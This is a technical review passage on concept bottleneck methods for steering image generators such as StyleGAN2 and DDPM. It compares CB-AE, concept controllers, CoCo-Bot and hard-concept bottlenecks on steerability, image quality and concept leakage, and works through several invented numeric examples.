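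Adding the cyclic loss without the intervened concept loss gives the highest concept accuracy and the worst FID in the table, and steerability drops by 1.7 points compared with image reconstruction alone. One would expect this if *E* and *D* had partly learned to match each other through changes that don't show up properly in the image. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2026) still uses a cyclic loss to promote steerability in a later design.

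Adding either intervention loss alone worsens FID, yet adding both lowers it to 9.52. A possible explanation is that checking the image with the labeller rules out bad solutions that the cyclic loss permits, while the cyclic loss keeps the encoder accurate. But the table gives one figure per setting and no measure of spread, and the full set of losses improves steering by only 1.6 points over image reconstruction alone. The evidence for image reconstruction is solid, at least on this generator. The intervention losses are meant to improve steering, but the evidence for them is mostly in FID and concept accuracy.

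### Where to cut the generator

The position of the CB-AE affects steering more than the intervention losses do. Kulkarni and colleagues tried it after each of four blocks in a DCGAN, a simple convolutional GAN, trained on CelebA. Steerability reached 47.3% near the middle of the network and fell to 27.1% near the output. They attribute the drop to the small number of layers left after the latent, which limits its influence on the image. A smile, for example, changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, but late layers mostly work on small neighbourhoods of pixels.

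In this generator, concept accuracy stayed reasonable at all four positions, even though concepts were hard to change at some of them. Anyone who chose the position by concept accuracy alone could easily lose 20 points of steerability.

### How accurate the concept predictions are

Kulkarni and colleagues measured concept accuracy on 5,000 generated images. The CelebA-HQ StyleGAN2 scored 86.04%, or about one disagreement with the evaluator per image, since each face has eight concepts. The paper's overall comparison of methods gives a similar figure, 86.56%. Always guessing each concept's more common value would score somewhat above 50%, because these concepts are roughly balanced.

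In *CoCo-Bot*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) retrained the CB-AE as a baseline and got a lower concept accuracy. It was 74.38% on StyleGAN2 with CelebA-HQ and the same number of concepts, or about two disagreements per face. Their poster also reports a score of 75.56% on CUB.

The two papers may measure different things. Kim and colleagues define concept accuracy as the agreement between the labels of generated images and the intended combination of concepts, which sounds closer to a test of control than of prediction. They may also have used a different labeller. Kulkarni and colleagues' CB-AE scored 76.08% when trained on labels from the 128-photograph CLIP adapter, so a weaker labeller could account for a gap of this size. Image quality was similar, with an FID of 9.77 in the new run and 9.52 in the original, which makes a seriously flawed replication less likely.

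Prediction errors explain only a minority of failed edits. On the CelebA-HQ StyleGAN2, the encoder disagrees with the evaluator about 14% of the time, but about 60% of direct interventions fail. Most failures must therefore come from later steps, either in the decoder or in how *g*₂ responds to the new latent.

Steerability also varies considerably between generators trained on the same faces. For Progressive GAN, an older design that learns to make small images before large ones, direct interventions on CelebA-HQ worked 29.31% of the time at 256 × 256 pixels and 26.48% at 512 × 512. Quadrupling the number of pixels lowered the success rate by less than 3 percentage points, and the training time stayed the same.

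### What ends up in the unlabelled channel

To find out what the 40 unlabelled numbers represent, Kulkarni and colleagues generated 5,000 faces with the CelebA-HQ StyleGAN2 and looked at the ten images with the highest values for each number. The faces wore earrings for one number and sunglasses for another. Neither concept was on the training list, so the CB-AE had learned both without labels, presumably because using a few numbers to record large, common accessories helps it reconstruct many images.

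This is only a correlation, as with any feature named from its top images. Women wear earrings more often than men, so the first number might mostly track the sex of the face.

The larger worry is that the unlabelled channel may also carry the named concepts. The CBGM has an orthogonality loss to discourage this leakage. The CB-AE has no equivalent, and Kulkarni and colleagues rely on the intervention losses to discourage it indirectly. An intervention changes the "smiling" logits but leaves the unlabelled channel unchanged. If that channel still encodes a neutral mouth, the decoder receives conflicting information, and the losses penalise it for drawing the neutral mouth. This trains the decoder to follow the logits. It puts less pressure on the encoder to remove the smile from the channel, because a decoder that ignores the redundant information satisfies the losses just as well.

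Information can also leak through the logits. The softmax depends only on the difference between a concept's two logits, so the pairs (−1, 2) and (4, 7) both mean a 5% chance of smiling. The concept loss does not constrain their sum. Since the decoder receives the raw logits, the encoder could use the sum to store something unrelated, such as the brightness of the background, and swapping the two logits would not change it. Eight binary concepts would provide eight of these unlabelled numbers. Experiments would have to show whether trained CB-AEs use them, but training favours doing so wherever it helps to rebuild the image, because that lowers the reconstruction losses.

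Kim and colleagues object to having the unlabelled channel at all. They argue that when an image depends on unnamed features, it is hard to ensure that editing a concept has a clear and reliable effect.

### Adapting the method to diffusion models

Because DDPM needs many passes to generate an image, Kulkarni and colleagues generated the training images in advance. Each training step takes a stored image, picks a random timestep *t*, and adds the corresponding amount of noise. The noisy image then goes through the downsampling half of the U-Net, which serves as *g*₁, and the CB-AE learns to predict concepts from the resulting latent and reconstruct it. The CB-AE must train on noisy latents because it receives them during denoising.

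The original DDPM was trained on timesteps *t* from 0 (a clean image) to 999 (pure noise). The CB-AE is trained only on timesteps from 0 to 400, because images beyond that are too noisy for concept prediction. During generation, the base model runs without the CB-AE until *t* falls to 400. The DDIM sampler covers the 1,000 timesteps in 50 steps, so the CB-AE is used in roughly the last 20.

This schedule limits what an intervention can do, because by *t* = 400 the model has already determined much of the image. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026), which steers a frozen diffusion model by rescaling its activations, also intervenes mainly at late steps, on the grounds that appearance and texture are easiest to change there. Late intervention suits changes to skin texture or lipstick better than changes to head shape.

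The losses also need some adjustment. The pseudo-label comes from the clean stored image, but an edited image is harder to label because DDPM's *g*₂ outputs only a noise estimate and no finished version of the edit exists at training time. Rearranging the noise-mixing formula gives a rough image, *x̂*₀ = (*x*ₜ − σₜ *ε̂*) / αₜ, but this single-step estimate is often blurry, and a labeller trained on sharp photographs may mislabel it.

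### What goes wrong in the images

The CB-AE can lower image quality even before any edit. Every image passes through the bottleneck, so fine detail that the bottleneck fails to carry is lost or redrawn. Kim and colleagues show CUB birds rebuilt by the CB-AE with visible artifacts. They chose these examples while promoting a competing method, but users can easily check for the problem in any generator by comparing *x* and *x*′ side by side. Changing a concept in *c* introduces the same errors, because the decoder rebuilds the whole latent from *c* even when only one concept has changed. Gradient-based interventions avoid this by adjusting the original latent instead.

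Unwanted changes to other features are easier to see when the user varies the strength of an edit. Kulkarni and colleagues did this for face images by mixing the original and edited concept lists:

*ĉ* = (1 − α) *c* + α *c*_int

The decoder receives the original list at α = 0 and the swapped list at α = 1. Values above 1 extend the edit beyond the swap. With the invented logits from earlier, α = 0.5 makes both "smiling" logits 0.5, so the probability of a smile is 50%. At α = 1.4 the logits become 3.2 and −2.2, and the probability exceeds 99%.

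The images changed smoothly between 0 and 1 for three edits: removing a smile, turning a male face female, and opening a closed mouth. This is decent evidence that the decoder has learned more than two fixed settings for each concept. At 1.2 and 1.4, the edits generally continued in the same direction, but the hair or skin sometimes changed colour too, so a user who pushes an edit too far may get a different-looking person.

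Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that developers could use these unwanted changes to find spurious correlations in a generator. That might work, but the decoder is also a trained network, and beyond α = 1 its input logits may be unlike any it was trained on. A change of skin colour could therefore come mostly from the decoder rather than the generator. A developer who sees such a change should check whether skin colour also correlates with the edited concept in the generator's unedited images.

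In diffusion models, the commonest disappointment is an edit that does too little. On the CelebA-HQ DDPM, Kulkarni and colleagues show failed examples in which the target concept barely changes, and others in which the hairstyle shifts slightly. The weakness also shows in their steerability results for direct interventions on CelebA:

| Target concept | GAN | DDPM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling | 64.5% | 29.8% |
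| Mouth open | 51.3% | 34.9% |
| High cheekbones | 48.1% | 15.7% |
| Male | 35.0% | 39.6% |
| Wavy hair | 27.6% | 21.0% |

The average over these five concepts is 45% for the GAN and 28% for DDPM. Plausible causes are that the encoder works from noisy latents, the first 30 sampling steps run without the CB-AE, and the U-Net's skip connections carry features of the unedited image around the bottleneck. The gap also fits the argument in *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* that such bottlenecks suit GANs better. "Male" is an exception, since it worked slightly better in DDPM than in the GAN. One would expect the opposite if late steps could change only surface texture, unless the evaluator judges sex largely by things like makeup.

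A weak edit can be confusing because the edited concept list will show a 95% chance of smiling next to a face that has hardly changed. That number is what the user set through the swap, so it doesn't measure the new image. Running the evaluator on the finished image gives an independent reading.

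## Steering by gradient with a concept controller

A direct intervention on a CB-AE discards the latent *w*, and the decoder builds a new one from the edited concept list. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried keeping *w* and searching for a small change δ that makes the encoder predict the wanted concepts. The generator then makes the image from *w* + δ. On the CelebA-HQ StyleGAN2, with the same trained CB-AE, this raised steerability from about 40% to about 62%.

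### Searching for a small change

Let *c*\* be the wanted concept values, for example the current ones with "smiling" switched on. The search uses the concept loss *L*_c from training:

δ\* = argmin *L*_c(*E*(*w* + δ), *c*\*), with every coordinate of δ between −ε and ε

*x*\* = *g*₂(*w* + δ\*)

The encoder was trained with this same loss, but here its weights stay fixed and the gradients change the latent. The bound ε keeps the new latent close to one that the generator produced itself. Because *c*\* also includes the other concepts at their current values, a change that opens the mouth raises the loss if the encoder detects it.

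To find δ, Kulkarni and colleagues use the randomised fast gradient sign method with many steps. The method comes from research on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Fast is better than free* (2020) used it to generate attacks with little compute, so that classifiers could learn to resist them by training on them. The method starts from a random δ inside the bound. Each step moves every coordinate by the same fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the loss, then returns any coordinate that has passed ±ε to that limit.

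Suppose a latent has only two numbers, *w* = (0.50, 0.20), and the encoder computes the log-odds of a smile as 20*w*₁ − 10*w*₂ − 9.5. For this latent the log-odds are −1.5, which is a probability of 18%. With ε = 0.1, steps of 0.05 and an invented random start, the search goes like this:

| | δ | Log-odds | Probability of a smile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random start | (0.02, 0.06) | −1.7 | 15% |
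| Step 1 | (0.07, 0.01) | −0.2 | 45% |
| Step 2 | (0.10, −0.04) | 0.9 | 71% |
| Step 3 | (0.10, −0.09) | 1.4 | 80% |

At the start, the gradient of the loss is about (−16.9, 8.5), so the loss falls if the first number goes up and the second goes down. The method uses only the gradient's signs, so both numbers move by 0.05 even though the first matters twice as much. In step 2 the first number would have reached 0.12, so the method cuts it back to 0.10. A fourth step would end at (0.10, −0.10) with a probability of 82%, the best this encoder allows within the bound. The method repeats the step because a real encoder isn't linear, so the signs can change along the way.

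Using only the gradient's signs also helps when the encoder misreads a neutral face as smiling. Swapping the logits can't add a smile in this case, as explained earlier. The gradient is small for such a face, but the sign step stays the same size, so the search still moves towards a smile unless the terms for the other concepts outweigh it.

### How far and how many steps

Kulkarni and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and 50 steps for most of their experiments. The limit of 0.1 applies to each coordinate, so the latent as a whole can move farther. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the length of a full sign step as √*d* · ε, where *d* is the number of coordinates. This length is 0.14 for the two-number latent above and about 2.3 for a latent of 512 numbers.

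Kulkarni and colleagues varied both settings on the CelebA-HQ StyleGAN2, with the CB-AE's encoder as the predictor. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, steerability rose but image quality fell, so they kept ε at 0.1. The FID axis in their plot extends to 80, roughly ten times the score at that value. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* reports a related trade-off for molecules, where a larger ε achieved the target more often but disturbed more of the other concepts.

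The number of steps mattered much less. Cutting it from 50 to 10 left steerability and FID about the same, and steerability stayed between roughly 55% and 63% across the range from 1 step to 50. A single step may do so well because it can use up most of the allowed change. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a single-step version of the method with a step of 1.25ε, which takes most coordinates from a random start to the bound. Kulkarni and colleagues kept 50 steps for images that are harder to change.

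FID in the step test was between about 7 and 8, somewhat better than the 9.52 reported for the full CB-AE on this generator. We would expect this if most of the CB-AE's loss in image quality comes from rebuilding the latent. On the CelebA-HQ DDPM, however, gradient-based edits looked worse than direct ones. There the module acts on a new latent at each of the 20 or so late sampling steps, so small errors may build up.

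### Dropping the decoder

In this kind of steering, the second half of the generator receives *w* + δ and never receives anything from the CB-AE's decoder. The decoder therefore has no job once training is over. Without it, there is also no need for the reconstruction losses, the two intervention losses or the unlabelled channel, all of which exist to make the decoder work. What remains is an encoder that predicts concepts, and this is the concept controller (CC). It has the same architecture as the CB-AE's encoder, and only the concept loss trains it:

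*L* = CE(*ŷ*, Ω(*w*))

Ω is the controller and *ŷ* is the pseudo-label. To steer, Ω takes the place of *E* in the search.

The CB-AE needs a differentiable labeller, but the CC needs only the labeller's answers, so people could label the generated images by hand, or a commercial model could label them through an interface that returns only text. Training is also simpler because gradients pass only through the small controller, while some of the CB-AE's losses also require gradients through the generator. The drawback is that edited images are never checked during training or the search.

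*Concept Guidance* (2026) mentions similar methods for diffusion models that train small predictors on a frozen model's features and follow their gradients during sampling. It also mentions newer methods that limit how far the sampler can follow a predictor that may be unreliable.

### Which version steers best

Kulkarni and colleagues compared the versions on nine generator-dataset pairs, and the CC scored higher than the CB-AE with gradient steering on seven. The exceptions were the GAN trained on CelebA and StyleGAN2 trained on CUB, where the CB-AE with gradient steering reached 65.11% and the CC 44.72%. Each score is an average over 16 targets for faces or 20 for birds, because adding and removing a concept count as separate targets.

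Results for five of the face concepts on CelebA show how uneven the comparison is:

| Target concept | GAN: CB-AE with gradients | GAN: CC | DDPM: CB-AE with gradients | DDPM: CC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High cheekbones | 66.0% | 50.9% | 51.3% | 61.9% |
| Male | 72.3% | 54.8% | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| Mouth open | 81.3% | 78.5% | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| Smiling | 67.3% | 53.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| Wavy hair | 38.1% | 23.4% | 45.4% | 65.9% |
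| Average | 65.0% | 52.3% | 56.1% | 59.5% |

With direct interventions, the CB-AE averaged 45% on the GAN and 28% on DDPM for the same five concepts. Gradient steering with the same encoder did better on each concept in both generators, and its average on DDPM was twice as high. Much of the weakness of direct edits on DDPM must therefore come from the decoder or the swap, since the late start and the skip connections affect both kinds of edit.

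The CC's lead on DDPM depends on "wavy hair". Without that concept, the CB-AE with gradients would be ahead by 0.8 points. In the GAN, the CC scored lower than even direct interventions for both "smiling" (53.8% against 64.5%) and "wavy hair" (23.4% against 27.6%).

The CC's advantage also shrank at higher resolution. On Progressive GAN with CelebA-HQ at 256 × 256 pixels, the CC scored 47.29% and the CB-AE with gradients scored 32.10%. At 512 × 512, the scores were 36.87% and 34.92%.

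The CC may usually win partly because its network has a single task, while the CB-AE's encoder also has to store enough information to rebuild the latent. In the two exceptions, the CB-AE might win because the cyclic loss trains its encoder on edited latents as well as natural ones, which could give better gradients when the search starts to change *w*. Neither explanation predicts which generators will favour which method. The 20-point gap on CUB is much larger than the variation between repeated steerability tests, but retraining a module from a different random start could cause more variation than repeating the test does. The CC won seven times out of nine, but it may not win on a new generator, so it is probably worth training both.

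### Whether the search only fools the predictor

The search could easily change the classifier's output without making a difference a person can see, which is a failure for steering even though it is the goal of an adversarial attack. In the two-number example, suppose *g*₂ does not use *w*₁. The probability of a smile still rises to 82%, but two-thirds of the increase in log-odds comes from *w*₁, which has no effect on the picture.

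High concept accuracy does little to ensure that a controller's gradients are useful for steering. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) points out that ordinary training doesn't require a classifier's gradients to match those of the data. Two controllers that agree on every unedited latent can still steer it in different directions, as with the made-up generator described earlier. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) likens guiding a diffusion model with a pretrained network's gradient to attacking that network, and warns that an adversarial gradient will spoil the guidance.

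In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) report that when methods for text-to-image models adjust the starting noise by gradient to raise a scoring model's score, they often do so by adding fine patterns that are barely visible at first, and then visible artifacts and collapsed textures. Their own method avoids gradients and changes only the coarse structure of the noise, so they have an interest in this conclusion. *MIRA* (2025) found a similar problem with Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL, where optimising the noise for a reward moved the images away from what the model normally produces. It added a penalty for that drift, and people preferred its images to those of a leading earlier method in about 80% of comparisons.

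*DiG-IN* (2023), however, optimised images through a diffusion model against a classifier and found that the changes were mostly meaningful. Adversarial noise is hard to produce this way because the generator has learned to make plausible pictures. Even so, averaging the gradient over several cropped and noisy views of each image improved the results. Using a generator doesn't guarantee meaningful changes, because *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model and a classifier's gradient to make images that classifiers misclassify. Stronger guidance caused more misclassifications, though too much of it damaged the images.

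For the CC, the main reply is that steerability isn't measured from the controller's output. Kulkarni and colleagues scored each finished image with a separate evaluator, a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs. If δ changes the controller's output but not the picture, the evaluator still detects no smile and the edit counts as a failure. So the CC's successes can't be edits that exist only in the latent. Its failures may well include many of these, and it would be easy to find out how many by counting the failed edits that the controller classifies as successful.

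The evaluator's output is weaker evidence that a person would see the change. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that adversarial images often fool more than one classifier. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that pixel changes designed to fool some image classifiers worked almost as well on others trained separately. A CC is less exposed to this problem than the methods Ye and colleagues criticise, because its search doesn't use gradients from any classifier that looks at pixels, so a pattern that fools the evaluator would have to appear by accident when *g*₂ renders the new latent.

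The supervised labeller and the evaluator may also share shortcuts learned from human labels, which can make an edit look successful even without an adversarial pattern. If both treat heavy makeup as a sign that a face is female, an edit that adds makeup can count as a change of sex. The evaluator also doesn't measure side effects, and Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that an edit that successfully adds a smile may also change hair colour. They also had people judge images, which tests more directly whether the edit is visible and is discussed later with the other measurements.

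A comparison with random changes of the same size would also help, because some generators are very sensitive. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) put a CB-AE with 15 concepts into a StyleGAN trained on CUB and added random noise to the generator's input. Noise of length 0.1 changed 0.8 of the 15 concept readings on average, and noise of length 0.8 changed 4.1. An ordinary classifier predicted a different bird species for 42% of images with the smaller noise and 93% with the larger. They added the noise to *z*, not *w*, so these lengths don't translate into values of ε. But if undirected noise can change a quarter of the concept readings, part of a 45% success rate on birds could come from moving the latent in any direction. Running the evaluator on images made with random signs in δ would measure that part.

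### Steering without a bottleneck

Attaching a CC to a generator does not change its images until somebody runs the search, because the controller is not on the path to the image. In a generator with a CB-AE, every image passes through the concept list. Kulkarni and colleagues call such a generator interpretable by design in this sense, although the unlabelled channel weakens that claim. They compare the CC to *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which applies concept interventions to classifiers that have no bottleneck.

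The CB-AE's best steering results have the same limitation. Gradient steering passes the edited latent straight to *g*₂, bypassing the bottleneck, so the 65.11% score on CUB is evidence about the encoder's gradients, not about whether the concept list controls the image.

A successful gradient edit shows that changing *w* by δ can add a smile, but not which part of *w* normally produces one. The sign method moves nearly every coordinate, including those that barely affect the prediction, so the size of a coordinate's change doesn't indicate its importance. The search also computes a new δ for each image, so there is no single "smile" direction to examine or reuse.

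## Removing the unlabelled channel from the bottleneck

A CB-AE with eight face concepts passes 56 numbers to its decoder, 40 of which are unlabelled. If most of the face comes from those 40, the labelled concepts explain little of the image. Kim and colleagues worry especially about edits to several concepts at once, which are harder to keep consistent when unlabelled numbers also affect the image. They propose removing the unlabelled channel. Whether that helps depends on what information leaks through the channel and how much harm it does, which researchers still dispute.

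### How a concept can leak

Training a number to predict a concept doesn't stop that number from encoding other things too. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that in the worst case it could encode the whole input and still predict the concept perfectly. In this invented example, a score for "smiling" also encodes glasses:

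| Face | Score for "smiling" | Rounded score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling, no glasses | 0.9 | 1 |
| Smiling, glasses | 0.8 | 1 |
| Neutral, no glasses | 0.1 | 0 |
| Neutral, glasses | 0.2 | 0 |

Rounding the score gives the correct label for all four faces, so concept accuracy is 100%. But a decoder can also infer from the score which faces have glasses, because only those faces score 0.8 or 0.2. If a user raises the last face's score from 0.2 to 0.9, the decoder may add a smile and remove the glasses.

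*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines this kind of leakage using mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Suppose smiles and glasses are unrelated and each appears on half of the faces. The score leaks because it reveals 1 bit about glasses, while the true "smiling" label reveals 0 bits. Information can leak more directly through an unlabelled channel, since no label restricts what the channel contains.

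Rounding the scores before the decoder receives them would remove the information about glasses. Researchers call rounded concepts "hard" and unrounded ones "soft". According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), classifiers with hard concepts often lose accuracy, because rounding also discards information the classifier could have used.

Almudévar and colleagues keep the numbers continuous but penalise any variation that the label doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, their penalty pulls the number towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, which leaves little variation that could encode glasses. Galliamov and colleagues (2026) report in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* that a related penalty improved classifier accuracy and the reliability of interventions. A similar penalty on the CB-AE's logits could limit how much extra information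 the encoder puts in them, but it would not affect the 40 unlabelled numbers.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete, as it nearly always is. If nobody labelled "scales", a classifier restricted to the labelled concepts may be unable to recognise a reptile, so it needs a way to use information that the concepts don't contain.

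He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means the unlabelled part contains everything the input reveals about the answer beyond what the concepts reveal. Localisation means the information each concept adds about the answer is in the component that a user changes during an intervention. To encourage both, he adds a loss that measures the classifier's error when every concept is set to its true value.

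He tested this on CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A classifier with 500 additional unlabelled units identified the species in 73.31% of photographs, compared with 47.61% for one that could use only the concepts. Both predicted the concepts about equally well, and the first classifier's species predictions improved as he corrected its concept predictions. He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two classifiers shared 4.31 of the five, while two concept-only classifiers trained from different random starts shared 4.45. Without the added loss, the overlap was only 2.01. So a classifier can have an unlabelled channel and still rely on the concepts, at least if it is trained to respond to corrections.

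However, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that localisation and sufficiency don't guarantee safe interventions. They constructed cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept makes the predictions arbitrarily worse. This can happen because a classifier can learn to combine the unlabelled numbers with the encoder's mistaken concept values. Correcting a concept while keeping the unlabelled numbers fixed then produces a combination that the classifier never learned to handle.

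They also trained classifiers on CUB with 80 lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 concepts helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the classifier did worse at some point than with no corrections. Adding a loss that penalises each correction that makes the prediction worse reduced this to 51.4%. Most of these setbacks were small. The largest increase in task loss during the corrections averaged 0.0054 without the added loss and 0.0004 with it. Species accuracy was about 78% in both versions.

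These experiments used classifiers, but mismatched combinations should cause problems for generators too, because an edited CB-AE still uses the unlabelled numbers from the original face. The CB-AE's intervention losses train the decoder on some of these combinations, but each training step changes only one concept. Training therefore covers edits to several concepts less well, so Kim and colleagues' concern about them is reasonable. Training on such edits could also address this concern, without removing the channel.

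Generators need an unlabelled channel even more than classifiers do, so it is important to check whether a CB-AE's unlabelled channel also encodes the named concepts. A researcher could train a probe to predict "smiling" from the channel's 40 numbers alone. High accuracy would show that the channel encodes smiling. Swapping these numbers between a smiling face and a neutral one would show whether the decoder uses that information.

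### Replacing the decoder with energies

Kim and colleagues call the first version of their method CoCo-Bot. It has no unlabelled channel and no decoder. Instead, it steers the latent of a frozen StyleGAN2 using an energy function, which assigns a number to every latent. By convention, a low energy means a likely latent:

*p*(*w*) = exp(−*E*(*w*)) / *Z*

*Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is impractical to compute, but steering needs only the slope of the energy, which *Z* doesn't affect.

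Training starts like the CB-AE's, with a latent *w*₀ from StyleGAN2's mapping network and pseudo-labels for the resulting image. The program then mixes noise into the latent, just as a diffusion model does with an image:

*w*ₜ = √αₜ *w*₀ + √(1 − αₜ) ε

A network reads *w*ₜ and the timestep *t* and outputs logits for each concept, such as ℓ⁺ for "smiling" and ℓ⁻ for "not smiling". CoCo-Bot uses these logits in two ways. A softmax turns them into a concept prediction, as in the CB-AE, and a function called LogSumExp combines them into the concept's energy:

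*e*ₖ = log(exp(ℓₖ⁺) + exp(ℓₖ⁻))

The total energy *E* is the sum of the eight concept energies. It has to serve as a model of natural latents, and the score-matching loss trains it for that job:

*L*_score = ½ ‖∇ log *q*(*w*ₜ | *w*₀) − ∇*E*(*w*ₜ)‖²

Here *q*(*w*ₜ | *w*₀) is the distribution of noisy versions of *w*₀. The program adds the noise itself, so it can compute the direction back towards the clean latent, and the loss trains the slope of *E* to match that direction. Older energy-based models draw samples through long random walks, which are slow and often unstable for high-dimensional data. Kim and colleagues avoid these walks by using the noise schedule.

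A concept loss trains the softmax predictions to match the pseudo-labels. Its weight in the total loss is 0.001, compared with 1 for score matching.

To generate a face, CoCo-Bot starts from random noise and repeatedly moves the latent downhill on a weighted sum of the energies:

*w* ← *w* − η ∇(*a*₁*e*₁ + … + *a*₈*e*₈)

The step size is η, and each weight *a*ₖ is 1 to activate a concept or −0.001 to negate it. StyleGAN2's synthesis network turns the final latent into an image. The printed formulas are inconsistent because the score-matching loss gives more likely latents higher energy, while the steering rule moves towards lower energy. A minus sign is probably missing from one of them.

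Like the concept controller, CoCo-Bot trains a small network to predict concepts from the latent and then follows its gradients. The controller stays near natural latents by limiting each coordinate's change to ε, whereas CoCo-Bot tries to learn what natural latents look like.

### Activating one concept and negating another

Suppose a user activates "smiling" and negates "heavy makeup" in a latent with two numbers. At the current latent, let the invented gradients be (−2, 0.5) for the smiling energy and (1, −3) for the makeup energy, and let η be 0.1. The weighted gradient is

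1 × (−2, 0.5) − 0.001 × (1, −3) = (−2.001, 0.503)

and the latent moves by −0.1 times that. With "smiling" active throughout, the weight for makeup has the following effect:

| Weight for "heavy makeup" | Change in the latent |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (activated) | (0.1000, 0.2500) |
| 0 (ignored) | (0.2000, −0.0500) |
| −0.001 (negated) | (0.2001, −0.0503) |

Negating "heavy makeup" has almost the same effect as ignoring it. If the energies have gradients of similar size, activation is a thousand times stronger than negation, so an activated concept can easily overpower a correlated concept that is negated. For example, if a user activates "wearing lipstick" and negates "heavy makeup", the lipstick energy may well add makeup.

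Kim and colleagues probably chose a weight as small as −0.001 to keep the latent natural. The energies together describe what normal latents look like, so a weight of −1 could push the latent towards something StyleGAN2 can't render well. The formula also can't leave a concept alone, since every weight must be either 1 or −0.001.

### Which state the energy favours

A more basic problem is that the energy formula treats "smiling" and "not smiling" alike, because it combines ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ with LogSumExp. Suppose a neutral face has logits of −1 for "smiling" and 2 for "not smiling", and a smiling face has the reverse. Both have an energy of log(*e*² + *e*⁻¹), or about 2.05, so the energy can't show which face is smiling.

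The gradient doesn't specify that the user wants a smile. It is an average of the gradients of the two logits, weighted by their softmax probabilities. On a neutral face, about 95% of the weight goes to the "not smiling" logit, and on a smiling face, about 95% goes to the "smiling" logit. A steering step therefore acts mainly on whichever state the latent already has, strengthening or weakening it depending on the sign convention.

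Giving each state its own energy could fix this. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does so for classifiers by making the concept's value an input to the energy function. The same image then has one energy for "smiling" and another for "not smiling", and the lower energy indicates the better match. In CoCo-Bot, using the negative log-probability of the wanted state as the energy would have the same effect.

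The abstracts of the later versions don't resolve the question. *EnCoBo* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes composing and negating concepts with energies that guide the latent directly. *CoBELa* (2025), the third version, negates a concept by subtracting its energy. Subtraction favours a concept's absence only if the energy is low when the concept is present and high when it is absent, and the original LogSumExp formula doesn't have that property. *CoBELa* reports reliable edits to several concepts at once, so its implementation may well distinguish presence from absence in some other way. Anyone who builds the method from the CoCo-Bot formulas alone would have to add a way to do this.

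### What supplies the rest of the face

CoCo-Bot's concept values can't carry all the information in its images, although Kim and colleagues say that it transmits all information "solely through explicit concepts". Eight yes-or-no concepts have only 256 combinations, and a generator limited to 256 different faces could hardly match CoCo-Bot's FID of below 10, so pose, hair, lighting and identity must come from somewhere else.

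One source of unlabelled information is the random noise at the start of steering. Two runs with the same eight weights but different noise can end at different latents, and StyleGAN2 receives the entire final latent rather than just eight values. The steering rule adds no further noise, so a user can compare two settings by starting both from the same noise, but the formula does not guarantee that the person in the image will look the same.

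The other source is the energies themselves. Score matching trains their sum to predict a denoising direction for every coordinate of the latent, including those that control the background. The eight functions must therefore encode background information too, despite having names like "smiling" and "male". This fits Almudévar and colleagues' point that a component can predict a concept while also encoding other information. The small weight on the concept loss makes this easy, because a function can lower the score-matching loss by encoding anything that helps to denoise faces.

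Kim and colleagues report no evidence of leakage, but they base this on a selection of edited faces they looked at. A more direct test would hold the eight weights fixed, generate a thousand faces from different noise, and measure what varies. Removing the decoder still has the practical benefit of avoiding the CB-AE's reconstruction errors, but the unnamed information has moved into the noise and the energies, where it is harder to inspect than in a separate list of 40 numbers.

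### Hard concepts in a generator

*A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models* (Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez et al., 2026) keeps a bottleneck layer but makes its concepts hard. This layer, the variational hard concept bottleneck (VHCB), represents the generator's internal activations with binary (0 or 1) latent variables, estimates the probability of each value, and maps these estimates to hard concepts. In the glasses example, the rest of the generator would receive 1 for both smiling faces and 0 for both neutral ones, so the "smiling" value could no longer indicate who wears glasses.

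The probabilistic design also lets a user generate an image directly from a chosen set of concepts, such as "smiling, male, mouth closed". A CB-AE can't do this from concept values alone, because its encoder must first compute the 40 unlabelled numbers and the sizes of the logits from a generator latent. The user can swap concepts only after that step. Martínez-García and colleagues consider this dependence on existing inputs a major limitation of earlier designs.

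VHCB reportedly improves steerability consistently in tests of both activating and deactivating concepts. The proposed explanation is that hard concepts reduce leakage, which fits the work on classifiers. However, making concepts hard doesn't remove information from any other channel the generator receives. Eight binary concepts can also distinguish only 256 cases, so additional variables or random noise must supply the remaining detail.

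Hard concepts also make gradual edits more difficult. With a CB-AE, a user can mix the old and new logits to get a partial smile, while a binary "smiling" value has no setting between neutral and smiling. This matters little for glasses but quite a lot for expressions and makeup.

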